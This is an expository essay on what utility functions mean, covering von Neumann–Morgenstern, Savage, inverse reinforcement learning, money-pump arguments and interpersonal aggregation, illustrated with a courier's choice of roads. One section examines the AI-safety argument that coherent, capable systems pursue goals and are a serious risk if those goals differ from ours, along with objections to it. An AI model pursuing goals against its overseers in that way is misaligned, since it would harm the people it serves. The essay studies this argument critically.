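# What a utility function means: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and inverse reinforcement learning

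## The three readings and the terms they use

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, philosophers use them to state what rational choice requires, and AI researchers use them to specify the goals of programs or infer the goals of people. The numbers look alike in all these settings but come from different data, and what a reader can conclude from them depends on the method used to obtain them.

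A courier has one parcel to deliver and a choice of two roads. If he takes the motorway, he arrives early (E) if it is open and misses the delivery (M) if it is closed. The back road always gets him there late (L). He likes E best and M least. Somebody reports that his utility for L is 0.8, on a scale where E has utility 1 and M has utility 0. What could the 0.8 mean?

The best-known answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In their method, the courier chooses between L for certain and a lottery (a list of outcomes with stated probabilities) that gives him E with probability p and M otherwise. His utility for L is the value of p at which he doesn't care which of the two he gets. If that value is 0.8, his utility for L is 0.8.

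The statistician Leonard Savage did not assume that the probabilities are given. In practice, nobody tells the courier the chance that the motorway is open, so he has to rely on his own opinion. Savage started from a person's ranking of acts, which are rules that assign a result to each way the world may be, and derived both the person's probabilities and utilities from it. On this reading, 0.8 means that the courier would be indifferent between the two roads if his own probability for an open motorway were 0.8.

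Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an algorithm fits a reward to a record of behaviour, gives a different sort of answer. Here 0.8 is the reward that, when assigned to a late arrival, best explains the roads he took on past mornings, given an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, called a behaviour model.

The three answers can differ for the same person. Suppose the motorway is open on 95 mornings in 100, but the courier remembers last year's roadworks and thinks it is open on only half of them. He takes the back road every day. When asked about lotteries with stated odds, he is indifferent at 80 per cent, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would give L a utility of 0.8. Savage's method, applied to a rich enough set of his choices, would also give 0.8, along with a probability of 0.5 that the motorway is open. An algorithm that assumes the courier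 knows the true odds and always picks the better road will give L at least 0.95, because any lower utility would make the motorway the better choice. The algorithm overestimates how much he likes arriving late because it doesn't account for his mistaken belief about the road.

### Order, size and the choice of scale

All three methods start from a preference relation, which is the agent's ranking of options, or from behaviour treated as evidence of one. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. He strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent between them if both hold. A function u represents the ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that, for a finite list of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete (it covers every pair of options) and transitive (if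 A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). This is a simple representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms ranks options as if maximising some numerical function.

People disagree about what the ranking consists of. Many economists identify preference with choice, or with a disposition to choose. On this view completeness holds automatically, because the courier has to take one road or the other. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If they are right, a courier who picks a road because the van behind is hooting may not rank the two roads, but someone who inferred his preferences from his choices would still attribute a ranking to him.

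Ordinal utility represents only the order of the options, so 1, 0.8 and 0 represent the courier's order as well as 100, 3 and −8 do. In cardinal utility, the ratios of differences are also meaningful, such as the size of the step from L up to E relative to the step from M up to L. These ratios stay the same under a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with a·u + b, where a is above zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a familiar example. Other transformations can keep the order but change the ratios. The table gives the courier's numbers on three scales and shows which road has the higher expected number (the average, weighted by probability) on each scale when the motorway has a 70 per cent chance of being open.

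| | u | 4u + 1 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (E) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Late (L), by the back road | 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Missed (M) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Step from L to E ÷ step from M to L | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Expected number for the motorway | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Road with the higher number | back road | back road | motorway |

All three columns rank E above L and L above M, so they are equivalent as ordinal utility functions. The first two also lead to the same advice about the road, and would do so at any other odds. Squaring the numbers, as in the third column, reverses the advice. Anyone who tells the courier to maximise expected utility therefore needs a reason to use the first column or an affine transformation of it, and the courier's ranking of E, L and M is not such a reason.

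The zero and the unit of a cardinal scale are conventions, so 0.8 does not mean that arriving late is 80 per cent as good as arriving early. In the middle column, the same courier has 4.2 for L and 5 for E, or 84 per cent. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

### From pleasure to choice under risk

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "utility" for the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or benefit, or to prevent pain. He thought the faintest pleasure a person can distinguish might serve as a unit, but no one managed to measure anything in it. By 1900 the economist Vilfredo Pareto had come to doubt that such a measurement was possible. He and the other ordinalists proposed to rely on choices, which they considered the only secure evidence, and choices between certain outcomes reveal only the order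 of a person's preferences. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that choices whose results depend on something uncertain also reveal how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, but his paper received little attention. Von Neumann and Morgenstern arrived at a simpler version of the idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a proof in the 1947 edition, and their work brought cardinal utility back into economics.

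Every later method has to meet the ordinalists' challenge, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, illustrates with drinks. Someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. We can set tea at 1 and coffee at 0, which only fixes the unit and the zero. Her choices among the three drinks then fit a value of −1 for milk as well as they fit −7. But suppose she would be indifferent between a certain coffee and a coin toss between tea and milk. Then milk has to be −1, since half of 1 and half of −1 make 0. If she would instead be indifferent between coffee and a gamble with a 7/8 chance of tea and a 1/8 chance of milk, milk would be −7. The two values now predict different choices, so the difference between them is no longer just a matter of notation.

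This reply depends on the assumption that she evaluates the gamble by its expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends the assumption as ordinary measurement, in which one finds a quantity that nobody can observe directly by relying on a hypothesis about how it relates to something observable. The hypothesis can fail, because a person may have preferences that no assignment of numbers fits.

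Ramsey's own approach was more ambitious because he did not take the probabilities as given. According to the summary in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he looked for a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent and which she thinks is as likely to be true as false. Bets on this proposition, which serves as a fair coin, measure how strongly she prefers one prospect to another. Ramsey then used those strengths to work out her degrees of belief in all other propositions.

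Bentham's sense of the word remained in use alongside the new one. The philosopher Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists write "utility" for a person's wellbeing when they judge policies, and for the value of a function that represents her preferences when they explain what she buys. By definition, she prefers whatever has more utility in the second sense, but it is an open question whether she prefers what is good for her. Broome thinks the double use has led economists into mistakes, and would like philosophers to stop using "utility" to mean wellbeing.

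### State, action, policy, reward and return

Work on learning rewards from behaviour has a vocabulary of its own. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which treats the courier's job as a chain of mornings. Each morning he is in some state, say at the depot with the radio reporting clear roads, or at the depot with the radio reporting queues. He takes an action, motorway or back road. Transition probabilities give the chances of what follows: whether he arrives early, late or not at all, and which bulletin he hears the next day. (Savage also speaks of states, but he means ways the world may be, such as the motorway being open, which the courier cannot see when he chooses. A state in the simplest Markov decision process is one that the agent does observe.)

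A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The courier's policy might be to take the motorway with probability 0.9 when the radio reports clear roads and 0.1 when it reports queues. The reward is the number the model assigns to a single step, here 1 for an early arrival, 0.8 for a late one and 0 for a missed delivery. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole history, with later rewards counting for less. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, an early arrival on Monday, a late one on Tuesday and a missed delivery on Wednesday give a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.72.

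An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, so the return corresponds to a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Each day's reward is only one contribution to the return. A courier who maximised each day's reward separately would ignore how today's choice of road affects tomorrow, for example by leaving the van with no fuel.

### Three uses of the term in AI

When AI researchers write "utility function", they may mean a description of what a system chooses. An observer looks at the system's choices and assigns numbers to outcomes so that the system always chooses the option with the highest expected number. The system itself doesn't have to calculate these numbers.

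They may also mean an objective in a program. Suppose the company replaces the courier with a driverless van, and a programmer writes 1, 0.8 and 0 into its route planner, which searches for the road with the highest expected score. Anyone can read these numbers in the code, but they need not match a description of what the van does. If the map wrongly lists the motorway as open, the van will drive up to the barrier every morning and miss every delivery, and an observer who assumes the map is right will describe it as preferring M. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring what it does, the objective is even more distinct from such a description, because it belongs to the training procedure. A commenter on *agi will have learnt utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes reward there as a signal that directs updates to the system, and distinguishes it from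 a utility function used to describe the system's choices.

Or they may mean an estimate of what a person wants, which a program can use to help her. Such an estimate can be false even when it fits all the data. For example, the algorithm that assigned the courier a utility of 0.95 for a late arrival reproduced all his choices but was wrong about what he wanted.

Arguments go astray when the word changes its use halfway through. A well-known case is the argument from coherence to danger, one version of which appears in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI. Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

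1. A highly capable system will choose consistently, because inconsistent choices waste resources.
2. A system that chooses consistently maximises the expected value of some utility function.
3. A system that maximises a utility function competently pursues a goal, and is a serious risk if its goal differs from ours.

In step 2 the utility function is a description. Step 3 needs something more like an objective, a target that the system works towards and would work towards again if someone got in its way. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that such a description is too easy to find to support step 3. Suppose the driverless van's steering jams and it circles the depot all day. If we assign utility 1 to exactly the sequence of movements it makes and 0 to every other sequence, the van maximises that utility function. If a mechanic switches it off at noon, we can instead assign the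 1 to "circles until noon, then stands still", and the van maximises that function too. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the general point that, for any observed history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others.

The trick depends on treating whole histories as the outcomes. If the outcomes are fixed in advance as E, L and M, an agent that prefers E to L, L to M and M to E has no utility function, so step 2 does exclude something. Shah's objection also leaves open whether capable systems will have goals. AI Impacts accepts his logic but holds that pressure towards consistency still moves systems towards goal-directed behaviour. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what happens to systems as people train and improve them, so it needs evidence about those systems. Finding a utility function that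 fits their behaviour doesn't provide that evidence, because one also fits the behaviour of the jammed van.

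## Utility from choices between lotteries: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Once the list of outcomes is fixed, some agents have no utility function, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which ones do. They start from a ranking of lotteries. For the courier, a lottery consists of three probabilities that add up to 1: the chances of arriving early (E), arriving late (L) and missing the delivery (M). Arriving late for certain is also a lottery, with all the probability on L. The theorem assumes that he knows the probabilities and can rank every such lottery, including mixtures he would never face with any real pair of roads.

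The expression pA + (1 − p)C means a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Suppose the courier tosses a coin. On tails he gets M, and on heads he tosses again for E or L. Overall he has a 1/4 chance of E, a 1/4 chance of L and a 1/2 chance of M. The theory treats this two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same chances. *Preference*, a chapter from a set of notes on decision theory, lists this equivalence as a separate axiom, called reduction. Other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery. Either way, the assumption excludes a courier who enjoys suspense and would pay extra for the second toss.

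### The four axioms

Completeness (A ≽ B or B ≽ A) and transitivity (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C) are the same conditions used for ordinal utility, but they now apply to every lottery and not just to a finite list of options. Completeness means that the courier can compare arriving late for certain with a gamble that gives a 75 per cent chance of arriving early and a 25 per cent chance of a missed delivery. He either prefers one or likes them equally. Transitivity means that if he prefers arriving late to that gamble, and that gamble to a coin toss between E and M, he must also prefer arriving late to the coin toss.

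Continuity requires that for any three lotteries with A ≻ B ≻ C, where ≻ means strict preference, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. For example, the courier must prefer a high enough chance of arriving early to arriving late for certain, and must prefer arriving late for certain to a low enough chance of arriving early. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes someone who violates this axiom. She prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Many people would say the same about themselves, but their behaviour suggests otherwise. The courier, for instance, accepts a small chance of a fatal crash whenever he drives to the shop for something he could do without.

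Independence is the axiom that does most of the work. For any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. In words, mixing the same chance of the same thing into two lotteries leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the courier prefers the back road to the motorway today. Then he hears that there is a 30 per cent chance the customer won't be in, in which case he will miss the delivery whichever road he takes. He should still prefer the back road, because the bad news affects both roads equally. (The usual list of axioms makes do with a weaker version that covers only strict preference. The stronger version makes the proof shorter.)

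### From indifference to a number

The courier's utility of 0.8 for L, on a scale where u(E) = 1 and u(M) = 0, comes from a series of questions that decision analysts call the standard gamble. He would rather arrive late for certain than take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of E and M otherwise, but he would take the gamble if the chance of E were 95 per cent. Further questions narrow the range to 80 per cent, where he is indifferent.

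There is at most one such point because he always prefers a higher chance of E. For example, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of E and one with an 80 per cent chance both contain an 80 per cent chance of E and a 10 per cent chance of M. They differ only in the remaining 10 per cent, which is E in the first gamble and M in the second. He prefers E to M, so by independence he prefers the first gamble. As the chance of E rises from 0 to 1, he therefore switches from L to the gamble only once.

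Continuity implies that he is indifferent at the switching point. Suppose he strictly preferred the gamble to L there. By continuity, he would still prefer it if a small enough chance of M were mixed in. But that would lower the chance of E below the switching point, where he prefers L. The same argument, with a small chance of E mixed in, shows that he can't strictly prefer L at the switching point either, so by completeness he must be indifferent.

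This number determines how he ranks every lottery over the three outcomes. For example, a lottery might give a 50 per cent chance of E, a 30 per cent chance of L and a 20 per cent chance of M. He is indifferent between L and an 80 per cent chance of E with M otherwise, so by independence we can replace L with that gamble without changing how he ranks the lottery. The lottery is therefore as good to him as a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74 chance of E with M otherwise, so its utility is 0.74. This is also its expected utility, 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.

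Wright's *Utility Theory* (2014), a set of lecture slides, gives the general version. A lottery yields outcomes o₁, …, oₖ with probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. We can replace each outcome oᵢ with a gamble that has a chance u(oᵢ) of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst. The total chance of the best outcome is then p₁u(o₁) + … + pₖu(oₖ), and since the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, he ranks lotteries by this sum. The sum is an average of the utilities, and it arises because probabilities multiply (a 30 per cent chance of an 80 per cent chance is a 24 per cent chance), not because we assumed that the agent calculates averages.

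We can use the result to predict preferences between lotteries that nobody has asked the courier about. A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of E, an 80 per cent chance of L and a 10 per cent chance of M also has expected utility 0.74, so he should be indifferent between it and the earlier lottery. If he isn't, he violates one of the axioms. The motorway's expected utility equals its chance of being open, so he takes it only if that chance exceeds 0.8.

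*Preference* shows that the method also works for outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. Suppose the company introduces a bonus, and the courier is indifferent between arriving early for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble between the bonus and a missed delivery. Half the utility of the bonus must then equal 1, so the bonus has utility 2. For an outcome worse than M, such as a crash, we find the gamble between a crash and E that he considers as bad as a certain missed delivery. If that gamble has a 1 per cent chance of a crash, then 0.01 × u(crash) + 0.99 × 1 = 0, and the crash has utility −99.

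How far are these numbers fixed? Suppose another function v also represents his ranking of lotteries by its expected value. He is indifferent between any outcome o and a gamble with a chance u(o) of E and otherwise M, so v must give the two the same value:

v(o) = u(o) × v(E) + (1 − u(o)) × v(M) = [v(E) − v(M)] × u(o) + v(M).

This has the form a·u(o) + b, with a = v(E) − v(M), which is positive because he prefers E to M. So v is a positive affine transformation of u. Conversely, every positive affine transformation of u ranks the lotteries as u does, because it multiplies every expected value by the same positive number and then adds the same constant.

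Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function satisfies all four axioms, so a person who violates any of them has no utility function of this kind.

### Allais's choices

The economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that many people make and that no utility function fits. In one version, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and each ticket pays according to which ball is drawn.

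| | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Ticket 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Ticket 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Ticket 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2, because ticket 1 makes them rich for certain. They also prefer ticket 4 to ticket 3, because both will probably pay nothing and ticket 4 has the much bigger prize. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three amounts in millions. If these people maximise expected utility, the first preference means that

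u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

The second preference means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. If these people are cautious, or a fifth million means less to them than the first, that only changes the values of u(1) and u(5). The table shows that tickets 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on balls 12 to 100, and so do tickets 3 and 4. According to independence, those 89 balls should make no difference to either choice. On the other 11 balls, ticket 1 is identical to ticket 3 and ticket 2 is identical to ticket 4, so anyone who prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2 should prefer ticket 3 to ticket 4.

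### Regret, and how finely to describe an outcome

A defender of the theorem can reply that the table leaves out regret. Someone who holds ticket 2 and sees ball 1 come out wins nothing and knows that she turned down a certain million. If she wins nothing with ticket 4, she has less to regret, because she was likely to win nothing whichever ticket she chose. If these are two different outcomes, they can have different utilities. Let plain nothing have utility 0, a million 1, five million 1.2, and nothing with regret −2. Ticket 2 then has an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, just below the 1 of ticket 1, while ticket 4 still beats ticket 3 by 0.12 to 0.11. A single utility function now fits both preferences, and they no longer violate independence.

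Such redescriptions are often reasonable. *Preference* gives the example of Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't once we distinguish staying at home out of cowardice from staying at home to avoid sightseeing in Rome.

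But the same move can make any choices fit the axioms. If every difference in circumstances makes a new outcome, a person who really does choose in circles can say that home-after-Rome is a different outcome from home-after-the-mountains. The jammed van was given a utility function in the same way. Gustafsson therefore proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Maurice can keep his distinction because he may rationally care about being a coward. But the four axioms don't determine which differences a rational person may care about. Whether Allais's choices violate independence depends on whether it is rational to care about regret, and a critic and a defender of the theorem may disagree about this while agreeing on all the mathematics.

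Describing outcomes finely also makes utilities harder to measure. The theorem requires Maurice to rank the mountains against staying-at-home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome, but nobody can offer him that choice, because once the mountains are on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson avoids this problem by describing the outcome in terms of what Maurice cares about, as staying at home without being a coward. Maurice could in principle choose that over the mountains. But this solution works only if we already know what he cares about, which the utilities were supposed to help us find out.

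### When the ranking has gaps

The standard gamble might not yield a single number. Suppose the courier prefers the back road when the motorway's chance of being open is below 0.7 and the motorway when it is above 0.9, but can't rank them in between, even after thinking about it.

We can test whether he is indifferent across the whole range by slightly improving the gamble. If he were indifferent between L and an 80 per cent chance of E, raising the chance to 81 per cent would make him prefer the gamble. If he still has no preference, he has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap, and his preferences are incomplete. No single utility function can represent them, because it would have to rank L above or below each gamble or give the two the same number, and u(L) can't equal both 0.80 and 0.81.

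His preferences can be represented by the set of all utility functions with u(E) = 1, u(M) = 0 and u(L) between 0.7 and 0.9. He ranks A at least as high as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. When the motorway has a 95 per cent chance of being open, every function gives it a higher expected utility than the back road. When the chance is 80 per cent, the motorway has the higher expected utility if u(L) = 0.75 and the back road does if u(L) = 0.85, so he neither ranks one road above the other nor ranks them equal. An observer who treats the road he then takes as strictly preferred will narrow the range for u(L) based on a choice that didn't express a preference.

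Completeness doesn't require the courier to carry a ranking of infinitely many lotteries in his head. Gustafsson compares him to a calculator, which can work out any sum on request without storing them all. On this view, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking when one compares the options. The courier with a gap in his preferences has compared the options and still has no ranking, so the analogy doesn't show that he is making a mistake.

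### Why obey the axioms?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms. To conclude that a rational agent maximises expected utility, one needs more, as *Preference* makes clear by setting out the argument in steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function u.
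3. This u is her true utility function.
4. So a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

Only step 2 is the theorem. Step 3 raises the question of what the numbers measure. The best-known argument for step 1 is the money pump, a series of trades in which anyone who violates an axiom loses money.

Gustafsson opens with a job candidate in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, since it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, since it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean lets him swap contracts for a $20 bribe each time. He swaps the full professorship for the assistant one, then the assistant one for the associate one, and finally the associate one for the full professorship,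 so he ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

The candidate could have foreseen this, though. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online forum post, objects that he treats each trade as if it were his last. Gustafsson agrees that this version fails against someone who knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one, so he changes the order. The dean now begins by offering to end the meeting if the candidate pays $20, in which case he keeps his full professorship. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to exchange the professorship for the associate contract, and if he refuses that too, for the assistant contract. After that there are no more offers.

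The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take the assistant contract because he prefers it to the full professorship. So at the second offer he is choosing between the associate and assistant contracts, and he would take the associate. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate contract. He prefers the full professorship by more than $20, so he pays. He could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing all three offers, and he knew the dean's whole plan from the start.

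A similar scheme works against some violations of independence. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket that has a 2/3 chance of turning into the coin toss and is otherwise worthless, so it amounts to a 1/3 chance of $3 million. An exploiter tells her that if the ticket turns into the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million for it, unless she pays him a small fee now. She knows she would accept the offer, so refusing to pay would leave her with a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her ticket. She therefore pays the fee, even though she could have kept the ticket for free by turning down the later offer.

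Both arguments assume that only the options still open should guide a choice. The candidate could reject this assumption and be resolute, planning to refuse every offer and then sticking to the plan. Gustafsson answers that, at the last offer, the candidate would be acting against his own preference, all things considered, which is irrational. If the plan instead changes what he prefers, he escapes only by giving up the circular preferences that the argument was directed against. This answer seems right in the candidate's case. Gustafsson's case for continuity is weaker, and he describes it as almost a money pump. An agent who violates the axiom will pay a fixed sum for a change in the odds that can be as small as the exploiter likes, but the exploiter runs a tiny risk of having to hand something over.

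### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Savage's theorem and several others as "coherence theorems", which they take to prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would have been better for the agent in some respect it cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that there are no such theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to a utility function and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does concern dominated strategies, but it presupposes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do use the possibility of losses to argue for the axioms, but they rely on further premises that may be false.

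The premise that Thornley attacks matters most for completeness. Suppose the courier with the gap holds a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of E, and M otherwise. Someone offers him L in exchange, and he may accept because he has no preference between the two. He is then offered a 79 per cent gamble in exchange for L, and he may accept for the same reason. If he makes both swaps, he ends up with something strictly worse than what he had. Thornley suggests that he avoid this by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option he turned down earlier. Once he has swapped the 80 per cent gamble for L, he therefore keeps L. If he knows the offers in advance, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences, this policy never requires him to act against a preference, and no money pump for completeness works against him.

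Gustafsson had considered a proposal of this kind and rejected it. He argues that once the 80 per cent gamble is no longer available, it is a sunk cost, and the courier should compare only what he can still get. Gustafsson uses that assumption to build a money pump that does force the loss. The courier again holds the 80 per cent gamble and knows that he will get four offers, one after another, until he accepts one: a 79 per cent gamble, a 78 per cent gamble, L, and L with a small fine.

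At the last offer he might keep the 80 per cent gamble or take L with the fine, since he has no preference between them. At the third offer he therefore accepts L, because refusing could leave him with the fine and would not get him anything he prefers to L. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between the 78 per cent gamble and L, and might take either. Given these later choices, refusing the 79 per cent gamble at the first offer could leave him with the 78 per cent gamble and would not get him anything he prefers to the 79 per cent one. So he accepts the 79 per cent gamble, although he could have kept the 80 per cent one.

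If the courier follows Thornley's policy, the chain breaks. He won't take the 78 per cent gamble after refusing the 79 per cent one, or L with a fine after refusing L, so he has nothing to protect himself from. The disagreement is about whether his past refusals may guide him when he has no preference between the remaining options. Resoluteness is easier to defend here than it was for the job candidate, who had to act against a preference to stick to his plan, because the courier only has to settle a choice that his preferences leave open.

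Gustafsson relies on completeness in his arguments for transitivity, continuity and the version of independence that the theorem needs. His arguments against circular preferences and the coin-toss pattern don't use it, so those two results still stand if Thornley is right, but they are too weak to give the agent a utility function.

Thornley also points out that Gustafsson argues about what rationality requires, whereas the AI safety writers want to predict what advanced systems will do. The difference affects one of Gustafsson's premises, that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. A system that never meets the dean, or anyone like him, loses nothing by having circular preferences.

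One critic replied to Thornley that a coherence theorem is easy to state. If an agent has a price for switching between any two situations, and never loses money overall on a series of switches that returns it to its starting point, then it has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but didn't think the result should be called a coherence theorem, since it doesn't give the agent a utility function. The result also assumes completeness, because it requires the agent to have a price for every switch. The critic thought Thornley was reading the AI safety writers too literally, because informal statements of theorems usually leave out some assumptions. But the critic agreed that completeness was open to doubt, and said he had made much the same objection himself when he pointed out that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences at all.

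## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers measure

The courier's choices between lotteries give arriving late (L) a utility of 0.8, on a scale where arriving early (E) has 1 and missing the delivery (M) has 0. Suppose we ask him how much the three outcomes matter to him, without mentioning gambles, and he says that going from M to L matters exactly as much as going from L to E. This puts L at 0.5 on a scale of strength of preference. But he still won't trade a certain L for a gamble between E and M unless the chance of E is at least 80 per cent. Which of the two numbers measures how much he values L?

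### Two accounts of the same choices

One view, which we can call the strength account, is that utility is strength of preference. On this view, the courier has misreported how strong his preferences are. Perhaps he underestimates how much a missed delivery would upset him until a gamble makes him think about it.

According to the caution account, his report is right, but his utilities also reflect his dislike of risk. If s is strength, with s(M) = 0, s(L) = 0.5 and s(E) = 1, his utility u is a concave function of s, so equal steps in s add less and less to u. For example, u = s^0.32 turns 0, 0.5 and 1 into 0, 0.8 and 1. If he cared only about expected strength, he would take the motorway whenever it had more than a 50 per cent chance of being open. He requires 80 per cent because he dislikes the risk of ending up with M.

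Both accounts assign the same utility to each outcome, so they predict the same choice between any two lotteries over E, L and M. Asking him about more gambles won't help us decide between the accounts, but asking about choices without risk might. Suppose he has to fix the results of two days in advance, and he doesn't care whether he gets L on both days or E on one and M on the other. If we assume that the value of the two days together is the sum of their separate values, L must be halfway between M and E, as he reported. A defender of the strength account can reply that the values don't sum this way, because two late arrivals in a row look worse to his boss than two separate ones.

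Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, compare a person's choices with the behaviour of a balance hidden in a box. If one arm is longer than the other, the lighter of two objects may tip the balance. We can still test whether two objects have the same mass by replacing one with the other on the same arm and checking whether anything changes. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove apply the analogy to people who choose cleaner air over a video recorder but name a higher price for the recorder when they value each separately. For the courier, s would correspond to mass and his caution to the unequal arms. But the analogy assumes that the objects have a mass apart from what the balance does, so we can't use it to decide whether L has a strength apart from the courier's choices.

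### Utility as a summary of choices

One response is to do without strength. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and Savage proposed that people choose as if they calculated expected utilities, much as an expert billiards player makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. They wanted to judge the hypothesis by its predictions, regardless of what people think when they choose. On this view u(L) = 0.8 summarises the courier's choices between lotteries, and the two accounts add nothing to that summary.

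Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa took a similar view in *Games and Decisions* (1957), and listed the fallacies that people commit when they forget it. One is to say that the courier prefers L to a 75 per cent chance of E because L has the higher utility, when we assigned the utilities to match his preferences. Another is to advise him to choose L over an 80 per cent chance of E because both have expected utility 0.8 and L is safer. The 0.8 already reflects his attitude to safety, so this advice counts it twice.

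Luce and Raiffa also warned against treating differences in utility as measures of strength of preference. The step from M to L is 0.8 and the step from L to E is 0.2, but it doesn't follow that the courier cares four times as much about the first step. The ratio only reflects the four-to-one odds he demands before he takes the motorway. The last fallacy they list is comparing one person's utilities with another's, which is a mistake because each person's zero and unit are conventions.

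The economist Daniel Ellsberg had explained in 1954 why the confusion was so easy. When older economists called utility measurable, they meant that people could compare differences in satisfaction by introspection. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is measurable because people can choose between gambles. Both procedures yield a scale fixed up to a positive affine transformation, so both can be called "cardinal". But they can yield different numbers, as with the courier's 0.5 and 0.8.

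Economists who trust introspection and those who trust only choices can both accept Ellsberg's distinction, but they disagree about which scale to use. This disagreement matters most when someone wants to add up different people's utilities.

### Adding up utilities across people

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who has to choose between societies without knowing who she will be in them, with an equal chance of being each person. She faces a lottery, so if she obeys the axioms she will choose the society with the highest average utility. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) reports Harsanyi's conclusion that people in her position will prefer utilitarian social arrangements. In 1955 Harsanyi reached a similar result without the imagined chooser. If every person's preferences satisfy the axioms, society's preferences satisfy them too, and society agrees with its members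 whenever they are unanimous, then society ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Suppose the courier has a colleague who likes taking risks. Both get the same welfare from each outcome: 0 for M, 0.5 for L and 1 for E. But the colleague is indifferent between L and a 30 per cent chance of E, so his utility for L is 0.3. Each is about to miss a delivery, and their manager can help one of them to arrive late instead. If she maximises the sum of their utilities, she will help the courier, whose utility rises by 0.8, rather than the colleague, whose utility rises by 0.3. Either would gain 0.5 in welfare, so the courier gets the help only because he is cautious.

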